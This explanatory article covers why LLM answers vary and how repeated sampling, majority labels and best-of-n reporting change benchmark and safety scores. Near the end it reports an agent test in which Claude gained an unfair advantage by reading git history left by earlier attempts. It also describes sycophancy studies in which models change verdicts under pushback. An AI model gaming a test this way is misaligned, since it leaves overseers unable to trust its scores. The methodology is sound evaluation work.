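# Non-determinism in LLM evaluations: repeated sampling, majority-vote labels and best-of-n reporting

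## What a test score measures when answers vary

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and a chat model is an LLM trained further to answer messages. Researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right or, in a safety test, the percentage of harmful requests it complies with. Chat models can be non-deterministic, meaning that they may give different answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The score therefore depends on how many answers the tester took and how the tester combined them.

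For years most testers took only one answer per question. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, attribute this mainly to cost and give an example of what it can hide. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the price works out at more than $10 per class attended. How many can he miss? With randomness switched off, Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly answered 4, though its working subtracted dollars from classes. With randomness on, 89% of its 128 answers were wrong. A test that takes one answer gives the model either full marks or zero on this question, and neither score shows how often it answers correctly.

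### From tokens to a per-item rate

A chat model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text before the next step, so each draw depends on all the earlier ones. If a model happens to open a maths solution in an unusual way, the probabilities for every later token change, and the model may well reach a different answer.

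Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by T before it computes the probabilities, so that a token i with logit zᵢ has the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 84% and 16%, and at T = 2 they become about 60% and 40%. As T approaches 0, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. In this limit, called greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at each step. In theory greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but in practice some variation remains.

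On many current models, users no longer control temperature. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic also tells developers to omit temperature in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and some values return an error. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for every value other than the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for that model. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS states on its *Claude Fable 5* page that temperature "must be 1.0 or unset". Anyone who tests these models therefore has to work with sampled answers.

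From here on, an *item* is one question, prompt or task in a test. An *answer* is one response to one item, given in one conversation. A *run* is one full pass over all the items, with one answer to each. A *fresh conversation* has no earlier messages, stored memory or other carried-over context.

The *per-item rate* is the probability that a given model says yes, or succeeds, on a given item under fixed settings. Answers may vary between fresh conversations, but this rate stays the same if the model, prompt and settings do. In the karate example it was about 11%. When the reply is a single token, the rate is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using that probability instead of sampling where it is available. When a model reasons before it answers, the rate is a sum over every chain of reasoning it might write.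 There are too many chains to list, so the tester has to estimate the rate by asking repeatedly and counting the outcomes.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, did this on a large scale, taking 50 answers to every item in four benchmarks from each of four open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) at a temperature of 0.7. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, most rates were near 0 or 1. On the three harder benchmarks, which test expert knowledge, multi-step reasoning and instruction-following, the rates spread across the whole range in between. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, varied least on every benchmark.

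A model's answers to an item can vary without changing its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested five set-ups of the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,001 law items, with ten answers for each combination of item and set-up at temperature 1.0. The model gave more than one valid answer in 24.4% of combinations but switched between right and wrong in only 11.6%, because two different wrong answers both score zero. The 11.6% is probably an undercount, since ten answers miss many rare switches. If the model has a 3% chance of answering an item correctly, all ten answers will be wrong about 74% of the time.

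### What the score is an estimate of

When items have rates, a score is an estimate. The *target quantity* is what a reported number is meant to estimate, such as the mean per-item rate. Statisticians call it the estimand.

Miller writes the mark on item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average mark on that item over infinitely many repeats and εᵢ is the random difference between one answer's mark and that average. With right-or-wrong marking, xᵢ is the per-item rate, meaning the probability that the model answers the item correctly. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same setup, in which each item's rate is drawn from an unknown distribution, each answer is independently correct with that probability, and the benchmark score estimates the distribution's mean.

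The mean also depends on which items it covers. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody has written down, and estimates the mean over that population. This fits the usual purpose of a maths test, which is to measure skill at maths rather than performance on those particular sums. In a worked example in *SafeLLM4SE*, a proposed reporting standard for software engineering, Ortin (2026) estimates the expected success rate on exactly the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Both targets are reasonable, but they need different error bars because Miller treats the choice of questions as a source of random variation, while Ortin treats it as fixed.

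The sampling settings are also part of what a score measures. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable, and illustrates why with a small true-or-false example. Suppose that at T = 1 the model's rates of correct answers on individual items are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Greedy decoding turns items with rates above 1/2 into certain successes and those below 1/2 into certain failures. Three quarters of the items are above 1/2, so the expected score rises from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. If the rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding leaves the mean at 50% but triples the variance of the rates across items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Resampling answers to the same items cannot remove that part of the noise.

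Real models show shifts of a similar size, in both directions. Zhang and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling on the reasoning test MuSR. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, greedy decoding scored higher, at 74.5% against 71.1% for sampling. The choice can also change which of two models looks better. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Song and colleagues scored Qwen2-7B at 23.7 and Llama-3-8B at 23.5 with greedy decoding, but 16.1 and 18.4 when they averaged 16 sampled answers. Qwen's 0.2-point greedy lead is too small to mean anything, but Llama's 2.3-point sampled lead is not obviously too small. Zhang and colleagues prefer sampled scores, arguing that people mostly use these models with the randomness on. That preference seems right if the score is meant to measure what users will experience.

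### Two invented models

The effect of a scoring method is easier to see when the true rates are known, so the following sections use two invented models and a test of 100 prompts with yes-or-no answers.

- Model A says yes 30% of the time on every prompt.
- Model B always says yes on 25 of the prompts and never says yes on the other 75.

Each answer comes from a fresh conversation, so earlier answers don't influence later ones. The score is calculated the same way whether a yes marks a correct answer or a harmful one, but a high score is good in the first case and bad in the second.

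The two models give a similar number of yeses overall, but the yeses are distributed differently across prompts. Model B gives the same answer each time it sees a given prompt, so sampling it again adds no information. Model A is equally likely to answer yes to any prompt, so one answer provides very little information about that prompt.

Real models lie between the two. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of modest size, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). A judge, which is a language model that grades or classifies another model's answers, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. On the rest, the models behaved like model B. Consistency also varied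 by subject. Fewer than 80% of the 20 labels agreed on 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts, but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

Some of that instability comes from mixing four temperatures across Larsen's 20 answers, and some from the judge, which is not perfectly consistent. Five answers all sampled at temperature 1.0 still received more than one label on 13% to 24% of prompts.

### Four ways to get one number

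A tester who has collected several answers to each item must still reduce them to a score. Four rules are in common use.

| Rule | What the tester reports | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The share of yeses among all answers to all items | How often does a single answer come out as a yes? |
| Majority label | The share of items on which more than half of the answers are yes | On how many items is yes the model's usual answer? |
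| At least one of k, or all of k | The share of items with a yes somewhere among k answers, or with a yes in all k | Will k tries produce a yes at all? Will every one of k tries be a yes? |
| Best run | The highest score among several runs | How high did the score go on the luckiest run? |

Each of these questions is reasonable, though few leaderboard readers are asking the last one. Problems arise when a tester applies one rule and the reader assumes another, or when testers apply different rules to two models in the same comparison.

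Ortin illustrates this with three imaginary models on HumanEval. In a single run, the first model solves 0.658 of the problems, and the others solve 0.424 and 0.425. Averaged over 100 runs, the first model comes last with 0.328, against 0.529 and 0.540. On the best of ten runs, they score 0.931, 0.962 and 0.981, so all three look excellent. The example exaggerates how much scores vary between whole runs. When Ortin ran two real models on HumanEval repeatedly at the very high temperature of 2.0, the standard deviations between runs were only 0.011 and 0.020, compared with 0.15 to 0.34 for the imaginary models. But much smaller variation is still enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

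The choice of rule matters as much for safety tests as for capability tests, though the natural choice may differ. Someone who wants help with homework cares about the typical answer, but a company whose model receives the same dangerous request thousands of times also has to care about the rare one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had produced at least one harmful answer on 74% of them and Qwen on 64%. The temperature changed along with the number of answers, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated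 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes earlier research for mostly describing how often models switch between refusing and complying, without converting failures into an expected number of incidents at realistic volumes. By the arithmetic of Angell and colleagues, a one-in-a-million chance of harm over a million requests a day comes to one harmful answer a day on average. A user who sends one of the 313 requests once gets a harmful reply at the average rate across samples, which may be tiny even for a model that eventually answers 74% of the requests harmfully. A model can therefore do badly on one of these measures and well on the other.

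## Why the same prompt gives different answers, even at temperature 0

Two fresh conversations can give different answers to the same prompt for three reasons. First, at any temperature above 0, the software deliberately draws tokens at random. Second, the arithmetic behind the probabilities can come out slightly differently between requests, even with the same model and prompt. Third, the provider may have changed something between requests, such as the model offered under a given name or the software that runs it. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random draw.

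Testers need to distinguish these causes because repeated sampling does not address all of them. Averaging many answers smooths out the random draws and most of the arithmetic noise. But if the provider replaces the model halfway through a test, the answers before and after the change come from different per-item rates, and the average describes neither model.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

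Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for the sum of 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. With rounding, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

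Real machines work in binary and often keep more digits, but they have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

A language model computes its logits by multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the products. This usually happens on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work at the same time. Programs called kernels divide the work among the cores, and how they divide it determines the order of the additions.

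That order depends on how busy the server is. A provider's server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. A large batch has enough work for each core to add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and add their subtotals at the end. With the three numbers above, a single core adding from left to right gets 1000, while two cores get 1010 if one takes the 1000 and the other takes both 4s.

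A post by Thinking Machines Lab shows that batch size can change the result of a single matrix multiplication on a GPU. The lab multiplied the same row of numbers alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that can each be as large as a million. Rerunning the script on the same set-up gives the same discrepancy, because each calculation is exactly repeatable at a given batch size.

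A user cannot see or control the batch size, since it depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the answers look random to a user whose own request has not changed. LMSYS, the organization behind the open-source serving program SGLang, gives the same explanation in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

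Most rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because one token usually has a much higher logit than the rest. But suppose two tokens have logits of 12.31 and 12.30. If rounding lowers the first by 0.02, greedy decoding picks the other token, and every later step continues from a different text. The two answers may differ only in wording, or they may reach different conclusions.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

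Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

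Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader checking where Feynman was born would have marked all 1,000 answers the same. The experiment measures how often the text changes, which is only an upper limit on how often a score changes.

Before Thinking Machines Lab's post, the usual explanation was that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. If a kernel adds each core's result to a running total as soon as it arrives, the order of addition changes from run to run. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short commentary on the post, says he had believed this and finds the case against it convincing. Some kernels do add results in order of arrival, but the computation that produces a model's next token typically uses none of them. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results matched to the last bit.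 Rounding does make a sum depend on the order of addition, as the older explanation held, but that order changes because the batch size changes. Running the model on a CPU would therefore not solve the problem if the batch size still varied.

The company's remedy is to make the kernels *batch-invariant*, meaning they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. It rewrote the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens) and a normalization step called RMSNorm. Attention was the hardest. Kernels usually divide the stored entries evenly among the available cores, so 1,000 entries might be split into four blocks of 250. The new kernel fixes the block size at 256, so the same entries always make three full blocks and one of 232, however busy the server is.

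With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but they took longer to produce. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. The kernels had received little optimization for speed, so these figures probably overstate the slowdown of a polished version. LMSYS built a deterministic mode for SGLang on the same kernels within two weeks.

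Even with batch-invariant kernels, a different GPU or software version may change the answer, according to the post. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs, the type of GPU and the tester's own batch size can all change a model's responses significantly. A tester who runs an open model with no other users can therefore get different answers at temperature 0 just by processing 32 questions at a time instead of 8.

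### Which answers are most exposed

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. The study ran each exam question 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other, randomly chosen questions, using four open models on four kinds of chip. It tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step and compared them only up to the first point where the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, but about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. A 1,000-token answer has 10,000 such probabilities, so it would contain about 100 of these larger shifts.

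The large shifts occurred almost entirely where a token's probability was somewhere between 10% and 90%. The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, and the formula that turns logits into probabilities accounts for the rest. With two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the difference between their logits. A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much, which is largest at p = 50% and close to zero at either end. If d grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while one of 99% rises only to 99.09%.

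The shifts were similar across the four models, the four chips and even models of very different sizes. Fu and colleagues conclude that when one model's scores are less stable than another's, the likely reason is that its top candidate tokens are more often nearly tied or its answers are longer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching, two answers of 100 tokens would match about 90% of the time, two of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and two of 10,000 tokens almost never. Reasoning models are therefore especially prone to this variation, because they write long chains of thought before they answer. So are coding agents, whose scores vary from run to run.

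The study only partly settles the dispute over causes. Batch size stayed fixed within each set of runs, so something else about the other questions in the batch must have changed the order in which numbers were added. Fu and colleagues mention the scheduling of parallel work, which is close to the older explanation, but they did not test it separately. The other questions also differed in length, which changes the shape of the computation and would fit He's account just as well.

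### Ten runs at temperature 0

The best-known measurements of how this affects scores come from an earlier generation of models. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seed and ran every task ten times, with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

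They also introduced two measures of agreement. *TARr@N*, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the percentage of questions on which all N responses are identical, character for character. *TARa@N* is the percentage on which the answers extracted from those responses are all the same, whether right or wrong. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreement under TARa but not under TARr. These are some of the results with worked examples in the prompt, all in percent:

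| Model and task | Median score | Right at least once in ten | Right all ten times | TARa@10 | TARr@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting | 50.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 | 91.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 69.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college maths | 31.5 | 75.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo got only half of the accounting questions right but almost always repeated its answer, so a high agreement rate is not evidence of accuracy. On the directions task, GPT-4o's wording changed between runs on more than half of the questions, but its score barely changed. Longer responses agreed less often, as expected if each additional token is another chance for a near-tie between tokens to be resolved differently.

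The agreement rates fall as N grows, because a single different answer breaks agreement. If a model answers a yes-or-no question the same way with probability p each time, independently, all N answers agree with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.9, that is 59% with five answers and 35% with ten, so TARa@5 and TARa@10 scores are not comparable. The agreement rates also depend on the program that extracts the answers, and Atil and colleagues warn that theirs contained many hand-written rules.

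Their most quoted figure, a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst possible performance, is easy to misread because it compares the third and fourth columns of the table, which pool ten runs question by question. No single run of Mixtral on college maths scored 75% or 3%. One passage in the paper obscures this by giving the 72-point gap as an example of the difference between the highest and lowest run.

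In 2024 nobody outside the providers could say where the variation came from. Atil and colleagues suspected that servers were processing different users' requests together, and they had one good piece of evidence: the smaller Llama 3 gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the techniques that servers use for speed. A post by He explained the mechanism a year later, but it may not account for all of the variation. Mixtral's answers were so unstable that the host may also have been sending requests to machines with different hardware or settings. Atil and colleagues' paper appeared at a workshop in December 2025 as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. Its figures cover five models that are now old, so they can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

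### What seeds, model versions and temperature 0 guarantee

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted model. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0, both on its own service and through other companies' clouds. Many newer models don't let users set the temperature. Besides the models named earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 may reject a request that sets it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and the settings listed in Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference include neither a temperature nor a seed. GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities either, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Without them, testers cannot use Miller's shortcut of reading a per-item rate directly from the model, or predict the model's instability from the probabilities in a single answer, as Fu and colleagues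 suggest.

Reusing a seed repeats the random draws, but the token probabilities can still differ between requests. Suppose the software picks token A whenever the random number is below A's probability, and the seed produces 0.51. If A's probability is 0.50 on one request and 0.52 on the next, the software picks A only on the second. Such close calls are rare at any single step but more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer.

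Providers that offer seeds qualify their promises of repeatable output. OpenAI promises "mostly deterministic" outputs and returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when it updates the model's weights or the server configuration. Microsoft cautions that answers can differ even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Its example requests a story about the universe three times with the seed 42, and two of the stories describe a tiny point of light suddenly appearing, then differ in the next sentence. Cohere goes further and tells developers that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that updates to the model may invalidate it.

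Fixed model versions deal with a different problem, the provider changing the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to never changing the weights behind an existing model ID. Since the 4.6 generation, this has included IDs without a date, such as claude-opus-5. For some older models, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated version, so a careful tester uses the full dated ID. The software around the model can still change, including the code that samples tokens and the classifiers that screen requests for safety. In a safety test, a stricter classifier could raise the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same.

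A hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had impaired their understanding of images, without changing their names. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI intends the name chat-latest to point to different models over time, and it switched the model in August, October and November. Anyone testing a hosted model should therefore record the date of every answer as well as the model ID.

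### A repeatable answer is still one draw

If a tester eliminates this variation and gets the same answer every time, the test is easier to debug and another laboratory can check the result. But the tester has still seen only one of the answers the model might give. Users experience the per-item rate at normal settings, and a thousand identical answers give no more information about that rate than one answer does.

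Greedy decoding can give a repeatable answer that is badly unrepresentative of the model's usual behavior. Model A from the previous section answers yes 30% of the time on every prompt. If its reply is a single token, yes or no, greedy decoding always picks no, so model A scores 0% on every run, while model B still scores 25%. If a yes is a harmful answer, model A looks safe even though people who use it at normal settings get a harmful answer three times in ten.

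Sampling with fixed seeds avoids that distortion but can give a false impression of precision. If the tester assigns each of the 100 prompts its own seed, model A's score will probably fall between 25% and 35%, and it will repeat exactly as long as the tester keeps those seeds. Twenty runs would show no spread, although another set of seeds could have moved the score by several points. Using one seed for all the prompts is worse. On software that restarts its random numbers with each request, every prompt gets the same first draw, so the single-token version of model A outputs yes for all 100 prompts or for none.

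A tester can make an open model's answers both varied and repeatable by using batch-invariant kernels, sampling at the normal temperature and publishing a list of different seeds for each prompt. Someone with the same hardware and software can then regenerate every answer. This is not possible with a hosted model, so the tester should publish the answers instead.

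## Collecting repeated answers in fresh conversations

Repeated answers can be used to estimate a per-item rate only if each answer is a new draw at that rate. Statisticians call such answers independent given the item, meaning that once the rate is known, one answer doesn't help predict the next.

Suppose model A has a 30% chance of answering yes to any prompt. A tester asks it the same question ten times in one conversation, and it repeats its first answer each time. Over 100 prompts, about 30 will show ten yeses and about 70 will show ten noes. The overall score is still close to 30%, so it doesn't reveal the repetition. But model A now looks almost exactly like model B, which never changes its answer to a prompt.

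Real dependence is usually weaker than this. If any two answers to an item have a correlation of ρ, then k answers carry as much information about the item's rate as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten answers are worth about 1.8. Repeats can also fail because the rate itself changes, for example when a follow-up question expresses doubt or the provider updates the model partway through.

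### Asking again in the same conversation

A chat model reads the whole conversation before it writes, so its second answer depends on its first. Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how strong this dependence is in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave eleven recent commercial models 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They used 21 separate requests per story to estimate how often each model gave each verdict. Then they placed a verdict in the conversation and asked again without pushing back.

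On the moral stories, every model changed its verdict far less often than it would have if its answers were independent. When the conversation contained only the model's less common verdict, nine models together switched at 53% of the independent rate, or about 40% when a rationale was attached. So if a fresh answer would differ from the earlier verdict 80% of the time, an answer in the same conversation would differ about 42% of the time, or 32% with a rationale.

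Pushback has the opposite effect and increases switching, by an amount that depends on the model and the wording. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's switching rate by 38 percentage points over the same conversation without it, while a mild challenge that offered no verdict raised it by 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose more with the mild challenge (22 points) than with the opposing opinion (13 points).

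*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found a similar split in smaller open models on factual questions. Asking again almost never changed an answer, but saying "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable. The main request to answer again also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which probably explains some of the stability. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. A fresh conversation is therefore not a way to improve answers. If the model's rate of correct answers on an item is close to zero, independent answers will keep being wrong too.

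### Two exam studies

Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, collected repeated answers properly at a time when few others did. They uploaded screenshots of 26 multiple-choice physics questions to ChatGPT 60 times each, opening a new chat for each of the 1,560 uploads so that the chatbot could not base an answer on what it had written about earlier questions. They also avoided the regenerate button, which asks for another answer within the same chat, because they had noticed that ChatGPT tended to make the regenerated answer different from the first. They did not measure how often this happened, but such a tendency would make a model look less consistent than it is.

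El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, also opened a new chat for each of their 119 questions, but after the first answer they asked "Are you sure?" twice in the same chat. They tested the free versions of five chatbots in early 2025 and defined consistency as the share of questions on which all three answers were the same. Grok's consistency was 100% and ChatGPT's was 99.2%.

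Those percentages measure how a chatbot responds to a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), who built a benchmark around such challenges in *Certainty robustness*, point out that "Are you sure?" makes the model process its own previous answer as new input. A chatbot that chooses a given option in only 60% of fresh chats could still score 100% by keeping its first answer each time it is challenged. El Natour and colleagues suggest that high consistency may be a sign that newer models are becoming more stable, but only repeating the question in fresh chats could establish that.

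Copilot's accuracy was 84.9% on the first answer, 84.0% on the second and 89.9% on the third. The published counts imply that Copilot changed one right answer to a wrong one after the first "Are you sure?", then restored it and corrected six others after the second. A tester who treated the three answers as repeats would mistake these changes for random variation around one accuracy rate. El Natour and colleagues avoided this error by taking their main accuracy figures from the first answers alone. They also caution that the prompt may favor systems designed to revise their own work.

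### What carries over outside the conversation

Some chat products store facts about the user and insert them into later chats, so a new chat is not necessarily a fresh conversation. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Touma Sawaya and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 16 medical questions in separate chats and repeated them days later, without regenerating any answers. But they left the account's memory at its default setting, so the first round may have influenced the second. They report that 14 of the 16 accuracy ratings stayed the same, but in their table the number of top grades rose from seven to ten, so at least three ratings must have changed.

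Software between the tester and the model can also save an answer and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so that ten repeats are ten copies of one answer. The usual sign is a long answer that comes back word for word and unusually fast. Prompt caching, which many providers offer, doesn't cause this problem, because it saves only the computation done on the input and the model still generates a new answer.

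Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, can leave traces in files. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of code changes) from earlier attempts. Leftovers can also lower scores. If one attempt fills the disk, the next several may fail because of it. Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment.

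Even when conversations are completely separate, the provider's service may vary over time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no long-term drift. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the expected score by up to 0.14. They suspect server load but could not test this, and a study of one problem on one model cannot show how common such cycles are. A tester who collected every repeat in one afternoon could not detect such a cycle.

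### Repeating a conversation of several turns

Some tests spread a task over several messages, so differences in early turns affect everything that follows. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as coding and elementary maths, into pieces. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later, the user reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each conversation ten times with each of 15 models at temperature 1.

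Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when one message contained all of it. Putting all the pieces in one message as a list preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of its ten scores. On average, this gap rose by 112% to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. Four of the six tasks were marked right or wrong, so the gap for one instruction on those tasks is usually close to 0 or 100 points. An average of 50 on such tasks would mean that about half the instructions succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

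Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once. In the longer conversations, the gap was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. The simulated user caused part of the variation. With GPT-4o-mini tested at temperature 1, lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 49.8 points to 38.5. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may differ for current models.

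To repeat a test like this, the tester should restart the dialogue from the first message and let the model write every turn again. The whole dialogue is then the item, and its final outcome is one answer. Keeping the first four turns and resampling only the fifth gives the success rate for that history. This is useful for studying a single turn, and Huang and Zhang do it deliberately, but it hides variation in the earlier turns. If a model goes wrong at turn two in half of its dialogues, resampling the last turn of one dialogue will suggest that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

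### A collection procedure

The following steps apply to most tests that use fresh conversations.

1. **Write the rules first.** Decide what counts as a yes or a success, and how to treat refusals, errors and unreadable outputs, before seeing any answers.
2. **Fix the version and settings.** Keep the model ID, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools and output limit the same throughout. For agents, fix the computing resources too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, removing the limits on resources raised Claude's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points compared with strict enforcement.
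3. **Clear everything that carries over.** Where possible, use the provider's programming interface and send each item as a separate request with no history. In a chat app, turn off memory and custom instructions and open a new chat each time. Give an agent a new copy of its environment, with neutral names for users and folders, since Microsoft (2026) warns that such names can skew an agent's behavior.
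4. **Check that it worked.** LatticeFlow, which publishes checks for AI systems, plants a secret and a file in one session and looks for them in the next. If either turns up, the sessions are not separate.
5. **Randomize the order.** Finish one run over all the items before starting the next, and shuffle the items each time. If the tester instead takes all ten answers to item 1, then all ten to item 2, a change at the provider will affect some items and spare others, and will look like a difference between them.
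6. **Spread the runs over time.** Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect, and recommends running tests at several times and on several days. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, warn that a tester who measures noise only on quiet evenings may miss variation that appears under heavier load.
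7. **Log every answer.** Save the full text, time, item, run number, settings, model ID and any error message, including for failed attempts. Store the marks separately so that someone can regrade the answers later.

The rules in step 1 can change a score considerably. Most capability tests count a refusal as a failed answer. If the connection drops, there is no answer to score, so the tester can resend the request in a new conversation, up to a limit set in advance. Crashes in an agent's environment are harder to classify. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the system that ran them, but most of the tasks that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway. Dropping them from the total would therefore have inflated the model's score.

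Unreadable or missing answers often cluster on a few items. Polverini and Gregorcic counted the 8% of responses that chose none of the options as wrong. Almost all of these came from two questions, which together had only 120 responses, so excluding those responses would in effect have shortened the test from 26 questions to 24. In the medical study, DeepSeek could not process images and scored 72.3% when its 23 missing answers counted as wrong, but 89.6% on the text questions alone.

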